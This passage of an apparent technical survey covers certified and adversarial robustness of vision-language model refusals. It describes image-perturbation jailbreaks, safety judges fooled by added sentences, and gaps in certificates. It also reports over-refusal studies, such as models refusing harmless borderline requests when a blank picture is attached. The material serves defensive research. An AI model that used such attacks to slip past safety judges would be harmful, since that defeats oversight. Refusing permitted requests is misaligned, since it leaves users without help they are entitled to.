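In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers gave no improvement. Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the operation language models use to relate tokens to one another, because it has no simple limit on how much it stretches distances. This makes the approach hard to transfer to existing chat assistants.

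### Limits of the proof and limits on robustness

A robust model can receive a small certificate. Even the text-only system, which no picture can fool, gets a certified radius of only 1.60 if a developer smooths it with σ = 0.5 and takes 10,000 votes, because a system with a flat boundary just beyond that distance could produce the same votes.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the known limits of smoothing come from this lack of information. They studied noise spread uniformly over a ball. In 150,528 dimensions, moving the ball by 1% of its radius leaves only about 5% of it overlapping its old position. The usual certificate has no votes from the new 95%, so it must assume that the model changes its decision everywhere there. If the model actually makes the other decision only within a narrow cone, it does so in almost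 none of the new region. The certificate can then approach zero even though the vote hardly changes.

They also found signs of this in trained models. If the certificate's worst case were the true boundary, slightly wider noise would lower the majority's share of the vote, but it raised the share for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that using votes under enough different kinds of noise can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the smoothed model's true robustness. The number of noise distributions their general method needs grows exponentially with dimension, which makes it infeasible for photographs. Prior knowledge about the boundary can greatly reduce that number.

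But better proofs would not be enough for today's networks. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked food classifiers at 256 pixels per side, changes with an ℓ2 length of about 4.2 were enough to fool even the most robust one on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. No proof could certify a larger radius for more than a tenth of those pictures. The certified radii of 1 to 3 come from other networks and photographs, but the comparison suggests that better proofs could enlarge them by a small factor and reaching 12.2 would take more robust networks.

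A large enough certificate can force any system to refuse harmless requests. Suppose that two photographs differ only in a 10-by-10-pixel label, which makes the request harmful in one and harmless in the other. If each of the label's 300 colour values differs by half the full range, the photographs are √(300 × 0.25) = 8.7 apart. A system certified to refuse every image within 12.2 of the harmful photograph must therefore also refuse the harmless one, whatever training method or proof was used.

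## What certificates for vision-language models cover

Randomized smoothing certifies a decision with a few possible outcomes, but a vision-language model (a multimodal model that reads pictures and text) writes free text. Two refusals in slightly different words would count as different outcomes, so no answer would win the majority vote that smoothing relies on. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by using a second language model to sort the answers into categories.

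### Voting on answers

The text of the request stays fixed. The system makes n noisy copies of the picture, and the model answers the request once for each copy. The second model then labels each answer harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the usual smoothing formula gives an ℓ2 radius within which no change to the picture can make most of the answers harmful.

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, using the harmful requests and the picture from Qi and colleagues' attacks. They set σ to 0.5 and α to 0.001 and used up to 10,000 noisy copies. The judge was Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 copies, the average radius was similar to what Cohen and colleagues found for image classifiers. The average in this test can't have been above 1.60, the radius a unanimous vote gives with these settings.

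Detailed results for four randomly chosen requests show that the method failed to certify one, because the model's answers to it were mostly harmful. Smoothing can show that a refusal is stable but can't make a model refuse. Llama 3.2, which has stronger safety training, gave harmless answers more consistently.

The certified distance is too short to protect against attacks like those of Qi and colleagues, although Seferis and colleagues describe their certificate as a provable defence against them. Qi and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 16/255, which for a 224 by 224 picture permits a total change with an ℓ2 length of up to 24.3. The largest possible certified radius is about a fifteenth of that.

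### Certifying with fewer copies

Ten thousand answers per request is far too many for a live service, so Seferis and colleagues worked out how much of the radius survives with fewer. For n copies instead of N, they derived the approximation

radius(n) / radius(N) ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) / (1 − 1.64z/√N)

where z is 3.29 when α is 0.001. For 100 copies instead of 10,000, this gives 0.460/0.946, or 49%. The measured figure was also about half. Compared with 1,000 copies, 100 copies kept roughly 60% of the radius. The approximation fails below about 30 copies, where it predicts a negative radius.

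Four A100 graphics processors took 1.6 seconds to answer for up to about 50 copies, nearly the same as for one. They took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000. These times are short because the processors work on many copies at once. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service would already be using that capacity for other people's requests. There, 100 copies would use roughly as much capacity as 100 requests.

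### How accurate the judge must be

The certificate is about the judge's labels, and the judge can be wrong. Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, ε. If it labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true harmless share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the judge's error rate ε is 10% and it labels a share q of 80% of the answers harmless, then the share p that are really harmless is 87.5%. Whenever q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least q. They conclude that a developer can use q without knowing ε, if the judge is right more than half the time.

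This conclusion depends on the errors being equal in both directions. The following check is an original calculation and does not appear in their paper. Suppose the judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share a of harmless ones. Then

q = (1 − a) × p + m × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 40% of harmful ones, and the model answers harmlessly only 30% of the time. The judge then labels 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 58% of the answers harmless. It is wrong about only 28% of them, well below one half, yet the system would certify the model as harmless even though 70% of its answers are harmful. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius would be only about 0.08, but the certificate would still be false.

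When exactly half of the answers are harmful, the judge labels (1 + m − a)/2 of them harmless, so a majority vote is safe only if the judge misses harmful answers no more often than it flags harmless ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for four judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The last column below applies the formula to those rates.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Vote for "harmless" when half the answers are harmful |
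|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 45% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |

Three of the four err on the cautious side, so the simple majority rule would work with them. With ShieldGemma, 54% of the votes would be "harmless" even for a model that answered harmfully 90% of the time. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them with p = (q − m)/(1 − a − m).

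Near-unanimous votes are much less sensitive to such errors. If the judge misses 40% of harmful answers at random and all 10,000 votes still come out harmless, the corrected radius is 1.52 instead of 1.60. But real judges don't miss at random. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed sentences around harmful answers without changing the answers. One addition turned 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", and nearly all of these errors recurred in all three repeat tests. They affected about a third of the answers on privacy and disinformation, and none on malware. If a judge always misses the kind of answer that a particular request gets, every vote wrongly comes out harmless and the system issues its largest certificate.

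Better judges are available. None of the additions Zhou and colleagues tried changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open filter from OpenAI. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to grade only the harmful content cut its worst error rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

Wrongly flagging harmless answers does less damage here, because it only shrinks certificates or prevents them, but it seems common under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced by attacks, and rated 5,205 harmless. On a balanced selection of these answers, other judges did little better than chance. Because the sample contains only flagged answers, it is much weaker evidence of how often judges miss harmful answers.

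Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to be a nearly perfect judge. But their prompt to Gemma 2, the judge, included only the answer, not the request or the picture. "Yes, you can mix those two" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the picture shows, so a judge that can't see the picture will probably miss the kind of harm that makes multimodal refusal difficult.

### What the certificate leaves uncovered

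Each certificate applies to one picture with one exact text. If the user rewords the request, the developer needs a new vote, whose result can't be inferred from the old certificate. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the text to future work, because words have no obvious equivalent of faint random noise.

The certificate also does not cover pictures outside its radius, including those an attacker makes from scratch, so it offers little protection against a malicious user who can upload any picture.

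Even inside the radius, the guarantee applies only to the verdict of the vote, which is that most answers to noisy copies of the picture are harmless. The system still has to send the user one particular answer. If it sends the model's answer to the original picture, the vote doesn't cover that answer. If it picks one of the answers to the noisy copies at random, that answer may be harmful. In the earlier worked example, a change of length 1 could lower the vote to 88%, so about one answer in eight could be harmful without breaking the guarantee.

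If the system sent only answers that the judge had labelled harmless, the judge would be acting as an output filter. A perfect output filter would need neither noise nor a radius, because it could check the model's ordinary answer and block anything harmful, whatever picture the attacker used. The certificate is more useful for measuring offline how stable a model's refusals are than for protecting a live service.

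Seferis and colleagues also describe a version in which the judge groups answers that have the same meaning and the system returns one from the largest group. This would tie the certificate more closely to the answer, but they tested only the version in which the judge labels answers harmful or harmless.

Noise can also make answers look safer than they are. Suppose a user sends "How do I make this?" with a photograph of a bomb. If the noise hides the bomb, the model gives harmless answers to the noisy copies and the vote certifies "harmless", although the model might explain how to build the bomb from the clean photograph. The requests in the experiments were harmful whatever picture came with them, so the text-only system could have handled them without noise. The tests included no harmless requests, so they don't measure over-refusal.

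### Certifying the vision encoder

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the vectors that the vision encoder produces, which any later task can use. The method averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of a picture. It uses cosine similarity to measure how far an attack moves this average. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

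Let c be the average similarity between the encoder's vectors for noisy copies and its vector for the clean picture, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any change of ℓ2 length ε, they proved that

similarity after the attack ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the similarity stays above 0.75 for changes up to about 0.25 and above 0.5 for changes up to about 0.49.

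Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise for these certificates to be useful. CLIP's average radius for keeping a similarity of 0.5 was only 0.10. Xia and colleagues raised it to 0.46 without retraining the encoder, by adding a small network before it to clean the image and another after it to correct the vectors. Spread evenly across the image, a change of 0.46 still alters each pixel value by less than a third of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

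When a simple rule turns the vector into a decision, the guarantee also covers that decision. On photographs from 50 classes, the average certified radius with CLIP was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary smoothing. A developer could use the method for a filter that sorts pictures into harmful and harmless. The guarantee does not cover a chat model's answers, because the proof does not limit how differently a language model may respond to two similar vectors. Xia and colleagues thought certifying the whole model would be too difficult and take too much computation, so they tested it with attacks instead.

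The attackers had white-box access to the encoder and the added networks, and could change each value by up to 16/255. The system averaged only eight noisy copies. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA 1.5, with the range over three attacks.

| Task | No attack | Attacked, ordinary encoder | Attacked, smoothed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 92% | 1–3% | 63–71% |
| Classifying photographs | 92.4% | 3.8–8.2% | 84.8–87.2% |
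| Answering science questions | 54% | 22–31% | 43–47% |

Smoothing barely reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, which makes this one of the more encouraging practical results. But the proof accounts for little of it, because the attacks could make much larger changes than the proof covers. On a 224 by 224 picture, they could make changes of length 24.3, while the average certified radius for CLIP at this noise level was 0.27. Xia and colleagues also ran a stronger attack directly on the similarity score, with σ = 0.5, and changes of length 8 pushed the similarity below 0.5 for about 95% of pictures. None of the tasks involved refusing a harmful request, so these results don't show whether smoothing would protect refusals.

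### Text and image together

An attacker who can alter a picture can usually alter the text as well. Separate certificates for the picture and the text don't guarantee that the model withstands changes to both at once. If changing either one can lower the vote by up to 30 percentage points, a 90% majority would withstand either change alone, but both together could overturn it.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate that covers changes to the picture and the text together. The system adds Gaussian noise to the picture and replaces some text tokens with random ones. As in ordinary smoothing, the worst case depends on the odds that a noisy input came from the altered request rather than the original. Because the noise in the picture and the text is independent, these odds are the product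 of the odds for each. A single cut-off on this product gives the exact worst case.

They applied it to LLaVA-Guard, a filter that labels a request safe or unsafe before any model answers it. This avoids the gap between verdict and answer, since a blocked request gets no answer. The tests used internet memes whose text and picture are each harmless alone but hateful together. On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average results were:

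| Method | Certified change to the picture (ℓ2) | Certified number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Smoothing the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Smoothing both | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

Covering both weakens the certificate only slightly compared with covering one, but three tokens is only a few words. When the attacker may also replace existing words, the certificate covers just 0.33 tokens on average, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe meme safe. The noise also reduces accuracy more in that case. With σ = 0.5 and a 25% chance of replacing each token, the smoothed filter was 94% accurate when the noise affected only added text and 34% accurate when it affected all of the text. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per request on an H100 graphics processor.

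The picture radii are larger than those for LLaVA 1.6 largely because of the rule for blocking. Instead of a majority, Delattre and colleagues require only that more than 0.0046% of noisy copies look unsafe. When only the picture changes, the radius for a blocking threshold τ is

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where p is the lower bound on the share that look unsafe. With a majority rule, τ is one half and the last term is zero. With a threshold of 0.0046% it adds 3.91σ. A unanimous vote over 10,000 copies contributes only 3.31σ at the confidence level they used, so the low threshold supplies more than half of the largest possible radius.

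This threshold is conservative about letting unsafe requests through, as Delattre and colleagues say, but it also blocks a harmless request if the filter wrongly flags more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Their tests used requests that the filter should block, so they don't show how much over-refusal this causes. Much of the blocking in practice also seems to depend on the strict threshold. When they attacked the system within its certified limits, the average share of noisy copies that the filter classified as safe reached about 74%. The system still blocked these requests, as the proof guarantees, but a majority rule would have let many of them through.

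### Voting on incomplete text

For text alone, a system can hide words instead of replacing them. The system in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model many random selections of the words in a request, while leaving the developer's instructions intact, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. Language models handle text with missing words badly, so Cheng and colleagues first train the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments. They call this training noise-augmented alignment.

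Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of a white-box text attack on Llama 3 8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when 70% of the words were kept. They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 changed tokens. The measured drop may be real, but the certified radius doesn't follow from their proof.

Suppose a request has 100 words, the attacker changes one, and each selection keeps 70. The changed word appears in 70% of the selections. In the worst case, the model stops refusing in all of those selections. A unanimous vote to refuse would then fall to 30% and lose, so the certificate can't cover a change to even one word.

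The error is that the theorem states a weaker condition than its proof requires. Let ρ be the chance that a selection contains none of the changed words. The proof requires the winning side's lead to be greater than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem as printed requires only more than 1 − 2ρ. The printed condition guarantees that some votes to refuse remain, not that they are a majority. That would be enough for a system that refused whenever there were any votes to refuse, which is close to the rule that Delattre and colleagues used. Even under the printed condition, a unanimous vote over the 100,000 selections they used could certify at most seven changed tokens when the system keeps 70% of the words.

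The next table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows for a long request, calculated from the condition above. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

| Share of words kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
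| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A valid majority certificate for even three changed tokens would therefore require hiding about 80% of the request, which lowers the model's test score by almost 20 points. The helpfulness figures are also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues say they measure accuracy on harmless questions with MMLU, but for the version that keeps 70% of the words, they report 94.1% in their main results and 67.9% in their comparison of different shares.

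## Does robustness have to cost helpfulness?

Hiding most of the words in a request makes a model's refusals harder to overturn but also makes its answers worse. Similarly, training image classifiers to resist attacks usually makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using the same ℓ∞ budget in training and in the attack.

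| Budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | at most 1% at any budget below |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

A similar loss in a model that refuses harmful requests would mean that it refuses more harmless requests, complies with more harmful ones, or both. Researchers disagree about whether better training could avoid this loss.

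### One reliable cue and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers and has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η × y, where η is small, for example 3/√d.

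Each weak number barely predicts the label on its own, but averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable number.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can move every weak number that far towards the other label. The weak numbers then look exactly like those of the other class, so the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. For d = 150,528 the change is only about 0.015 per number, far too little to flip the reliable number from +1 to −1.

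The theorem is that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

For the proof, let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first number is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose first number is wrong. Its overall error rate is p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂, which is at most δ. After the attack, an input whose first number is right looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose first number is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would get that lookalike wrong, which has probability e₂. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input with a wrong first number right with probability e₁. Therefore

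accuracy under attack = p × e₂ + (1 − p) × e₁

When p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the overall error rate, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate. A classifier that uses only the reliable number is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data doesn't help, because the most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs relies on the weak numbers.

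### The same construction applied to refusal

Suppose the text is fixed and whether the request is harmful depends on the picture. The reliable cue might be the object in the middle of the picture, and the weak cues might be faint patterns in texture, lighting and background that are slightly more common in harmful pictures. A model that combines all these cues classifies ordinary pictures well, but an attacker can shift all the weak cues at once.

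Protecting only the decision to refuse, as one-sided certificates do, does not avoid the problem. The following is an original calculation from the same construction and does not appear in the paper. Let +1 mean harmful and −1 harmless, and let the attacker alter only harmful inputs. Their weak numbers then match those of harmless inputs, so only the first number can distinguish the two. With p = 0.95, these are the best results any model can achieve:

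| Over-refusal of unaltered harmless requests | Lowest possible compliance with attacked harmful requests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 4% | 24% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 52.5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

Lowering compliance from 5% to 2.5% reduces helpfulness so much because the model must start refusing half of the requests in which the reliable cue points to "harmless".

The tradeoff depends on the reliable cue sometimes being wrong and on the attacker being able to flip every other useful cue with a small change. Tsipras and colleagues found some sign of this tradeoff in handwritten digits. A simple classifier trained on only the pixels most closely related to the label was fairly robust, and adding less informative pixels made it more accurate but less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 ordinary ImageNet models, where the more accurate models tended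 to be fooled by smaller changes.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures are not like this artificial task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pictures with different labels in four standard datasets. The distance was 0.212 in the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 54 steps out of 255, while attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. It was 0.180, or about 46 steps, in a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

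If classes are separated by a gap of 2r, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r, as in Pal and colleagues' theorem on separated classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods. In the artificial task, the bell curves of the two classes overlap, so there is no such gap.

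Their experiments support the part about training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training photographs but only 44% accurate on new ones. On photographs of house numbers, they added dropout, a standard remedy for such overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With one robust training method, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, the best robust network with dropout was still about seven points less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary network.

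The distances are weaker evidence, because a sample from the artificial task would pass the same test. If we draw 50,000 examples with 150,528 weak numbers each, the noise alone almost certainly puts the closest two examples with different labels more than 5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, over 300 times the attacker's budget. Yet no classifier for that task can be both 99% accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a finite collection doesn't prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the distribution it came from. Their measurements show that the photographs in these collections don't force a tradeoff, but a classifier may still face one on new photographs.

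Theorists have not settled whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of classes with bell-curve distributions, adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites an earlier proposal that the loss arises because the models are too simple. In practice, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), the tradeoff remains hard to manage, though extra unlabelled data can reduce it.

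### Harmful and harmless requests can be identical

Whether a harmful picture and a harmless one are well separated can depend on the norm. The two photographs in the earlier example, which differ only in a small label, are 0.5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a nearest-class rule could tell them apart under any ℓ∞ budget below 0.25, or about 64/255. In the ℓ2 norm, the same rule tolerates changes only up to about 4.3, well short of 12.2.

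Dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, are harder because the distance between a harmful request and a harmless one can be zero. A fireworks technician and a bomber can send the same question with the same picture. If the developer considers the bomber's request harmful and the technician's harmless, no model can get both right without more information. If such identical requests make up a share s of both the harmful and the harmless requests, the compliance rate and the over-refusal rate must add up to at least s, even if no attacker alters any input.

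Wording often gives a clue to a user's intent, but malicious users choose their own wording. OpenAI gives two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. Its earlier model o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information. In the terms of Tsipras and colleagues, apparent intent is a weak cue that an attacker can change by rewording the request.

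*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text benchmark of 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Human reviewers agreed with the intended labels almost every time, so the versions are easy to tell apart as written. But across 20 models, rewording a dual-use request without changing its meaning could change whether the answer was safe. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1, where unsafe answers score zero, the models averaged 0.48 on dual-use requests. Most of the drop from benign requests came from unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, its helpfulness fell by only 0.04 on the dual-use one, so excessive caution was a minor problem here.

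A developer can remove some of the overlap by changing what counts as harm. With GPT-5, OpenAI began judging illicit requests by whether the answer would materially make harm easier, rather than by whether the user seemed to want help with wrongdoing. The model still refuses if the user states a clear intent to cause harm. Otherwise, the technician and the bomber should get the same answer, which refers to safety standards but omits the specific figures. The technician still doesn't get those figures, but leaving them out no longer counts as over-refusal under the policy.

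OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new approach was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others, and OpenAI reports that the approach makes models substantially more helpful. So safety and helpfulness can improve together, at least when nobody is searching for the worst possible input.

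### Refusing to describe a picture

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models for over-refusal using pictures of written instructions. Each picture showed either a harmful instruction or a harmless counterpart with a few words replaced, and came with the text "Describe the image". The benchmark has 1,200 harmful instructions in 12 categories and 1,200 harmless counterparts. Each instruction appears in its original form and in five altered versions: on a photographic background, on a noisy background, rotated, in smaller type and translated into Chinese.

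They think the best response to a harmful instruction is to describe the picture and warn about its content. Their refusal rate includes some of these responses, so the table also shows them separately.

| Model | Refused, harmless instruction | Refused or warned, harmful instruction | Described with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
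| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Most models almost never refused the harmless pictures. Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of them, which Ren and colleagues attribute to trouble reading the text or following the request. Refusal rates on the harmful pictures differed widely, partly because developers have different policies. Ren and colleagues treat describing these pictures as a harmless task, but they also call refusal "a valid design choice", since a description can spread the harmful text. Whether GPT-4.1's 70% refusal rate on them is over-refusal or sensible caution therefore depends on the developer's policy.

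The models that refused most were also the least stable. GPT-4.1's refusal rate varied by more than 25 percentage points across the alterations, and a noisy background alone raised it from 70% to 82%. The Gemini and GPT-5 families varied by less than five points on average, although GPT-5 Nano's rate of direct answers fell from 86% to 62% when the text was in Chinese. A refusal rate near zero can't fall much, which explains some of the difference in stability. The alterations were the same for every model and nobody optimised them to cause errors, so these figures are weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

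### Attaching a blank picture

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of attaching a picture by sending each model the same text requests with no picture and with a blank white one. Some of the harmless requests were neutral, and the others were borderline, meaning they sounded dangerous. Each figure below is based on 100 requests, and the arrows show the change when the blank picture was attached.

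| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% → 2% | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3 8B | 1% → 3% | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
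| Pixtral 12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

Refusals of borderline requests rose by 23 to 51 percentage points on the first three models, with no statistically significant rise on the last four. The first sample covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues retested the three affected models with 300 borderline requests from ten categories, and refusals rose by 35 to 52 points. On Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves without any added filter, refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs, so the effect doesn't require a company's hidden filter.

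Part of this is an ordinary change of threshold, since the affected commercial models also answered fewer harmful requests. Similarly, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra safety training made models refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. But this trade-off can be a bad one. Qwen3-VL answered only 2% of harmful requests even without a picture, so the extra refusals could prevent almost no harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer would have to be 280 to 670 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the blank picture's effect to be worthwhile on the three affected commercial models.

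Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused borderline requests 22 percentage points more often with a blank black picture than with a blank white one. Zhang and colleagues consider whether people attach pictures more often to risky requests, which could justify some caution, but it would not justify treating blank pictures differently by colour. Telling models to ignore the picture removed only about a quarter of the picture's effect on refusals. The instruction raised refusals from 15% to 47% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the blank picture alone had not affected.

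These results show the opposite of the supposed tradeoff. The blank picture contains no information about the request, so a model that ignored irrelevant changes would be both more robust and more helpful. The size of the effect may differ in newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests.

### How much of the tradeoff is proved

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable when the only cue an attacker can't flip is sometimes wrong. Nobody seems to have shown that this condition holds for pictures sent with harmful requests. In practice, image classifiers and vision encoders do lose accuracy when developers train them against attacks, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that better training can recover some of it.

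DUAL-Bench and the blank-picture experiment show over-refusal and sensitivity to irrelevant changes, but neither measured worst-case compliance, so they can't show how much over-refusal a given gain in robustness would cause. For dual-use requests, part of the loss in helpfulness depends on the developer's policy. A developer who judges requests by the user's hidden intent will inevitably make some errors, even without an attack. Judging the answer instead can avoid those errors, but it gives some honest users less help.

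## How far training has come

Adversarial training is the most widely used way to make a neural network resist attacks. At each step, the developer searches for a damaging change to a training picture, within a fixed size limit, and trains the model to respond correctly to the altered picture. Multimodal models trained this way make far fewer errors than ordinary ones when an attacker changes each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, but strong attacks still cause many errors.

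### Training on the worst allowed change

Adversarial training chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, t, y)

Here x is the picture, t is the text and y is the desired response. Suppose y is a refusal, and the model gives it a probability of 90% with the original picture and 20% with the worst altered version. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.11 for the original and 1.61 for the altered version. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the original picture, which is already low, so it changes the weights little. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered version instead, and keeps changing the weights until that version also gets a refusal.

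Developers can't compute the true maximum, so they use a short search, and the model learns to resist the changes that this search finds. A stronger search may find changes that the model doesn't resist, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust. The search also takes a lot of computation. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation.

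In a multimodal model, a developer can apply adversarial training to the vision encoder, the projection layer or the language model. Most earlier work retrained only the encoder. FARE, for example, briefly retrains a CLIP encoder on ImageNet, keeping its vectors close to the original ones so that the new encoder can replace the original in an existing model.

Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder adversarially from the start, on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. They tested how accurately it matched ImageNet photographs to a thousand written labels. Under attack with a budget of 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell from 76.6% to zero and FARE's from 70.8% to 35.4%, while the new encoder's fell only from 74.8% to 60.0%. The new encoder was also larger, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. On unaltered pictures, it nearly matched CLIP on ImageNet and beat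 it on sketches, 68.3% to 61.0%, but it scored only 46.1% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs, against CLIP's 77.5%. Wang and colleagues' claim that this robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures little or not at all therefore doesn't hold for every kind of picture.

### Captions and answers under attack

Malik and colleagues put several encoders into LLaVA and compared the models under white-box attack. They measured accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures, and scored captions for two collections of photographs by how well they matched human-written ones. The caption score is not a percentage and can exceed 100. The table shows averages under their strongest attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

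| Encoder and training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.5% | under 1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust image classifier | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
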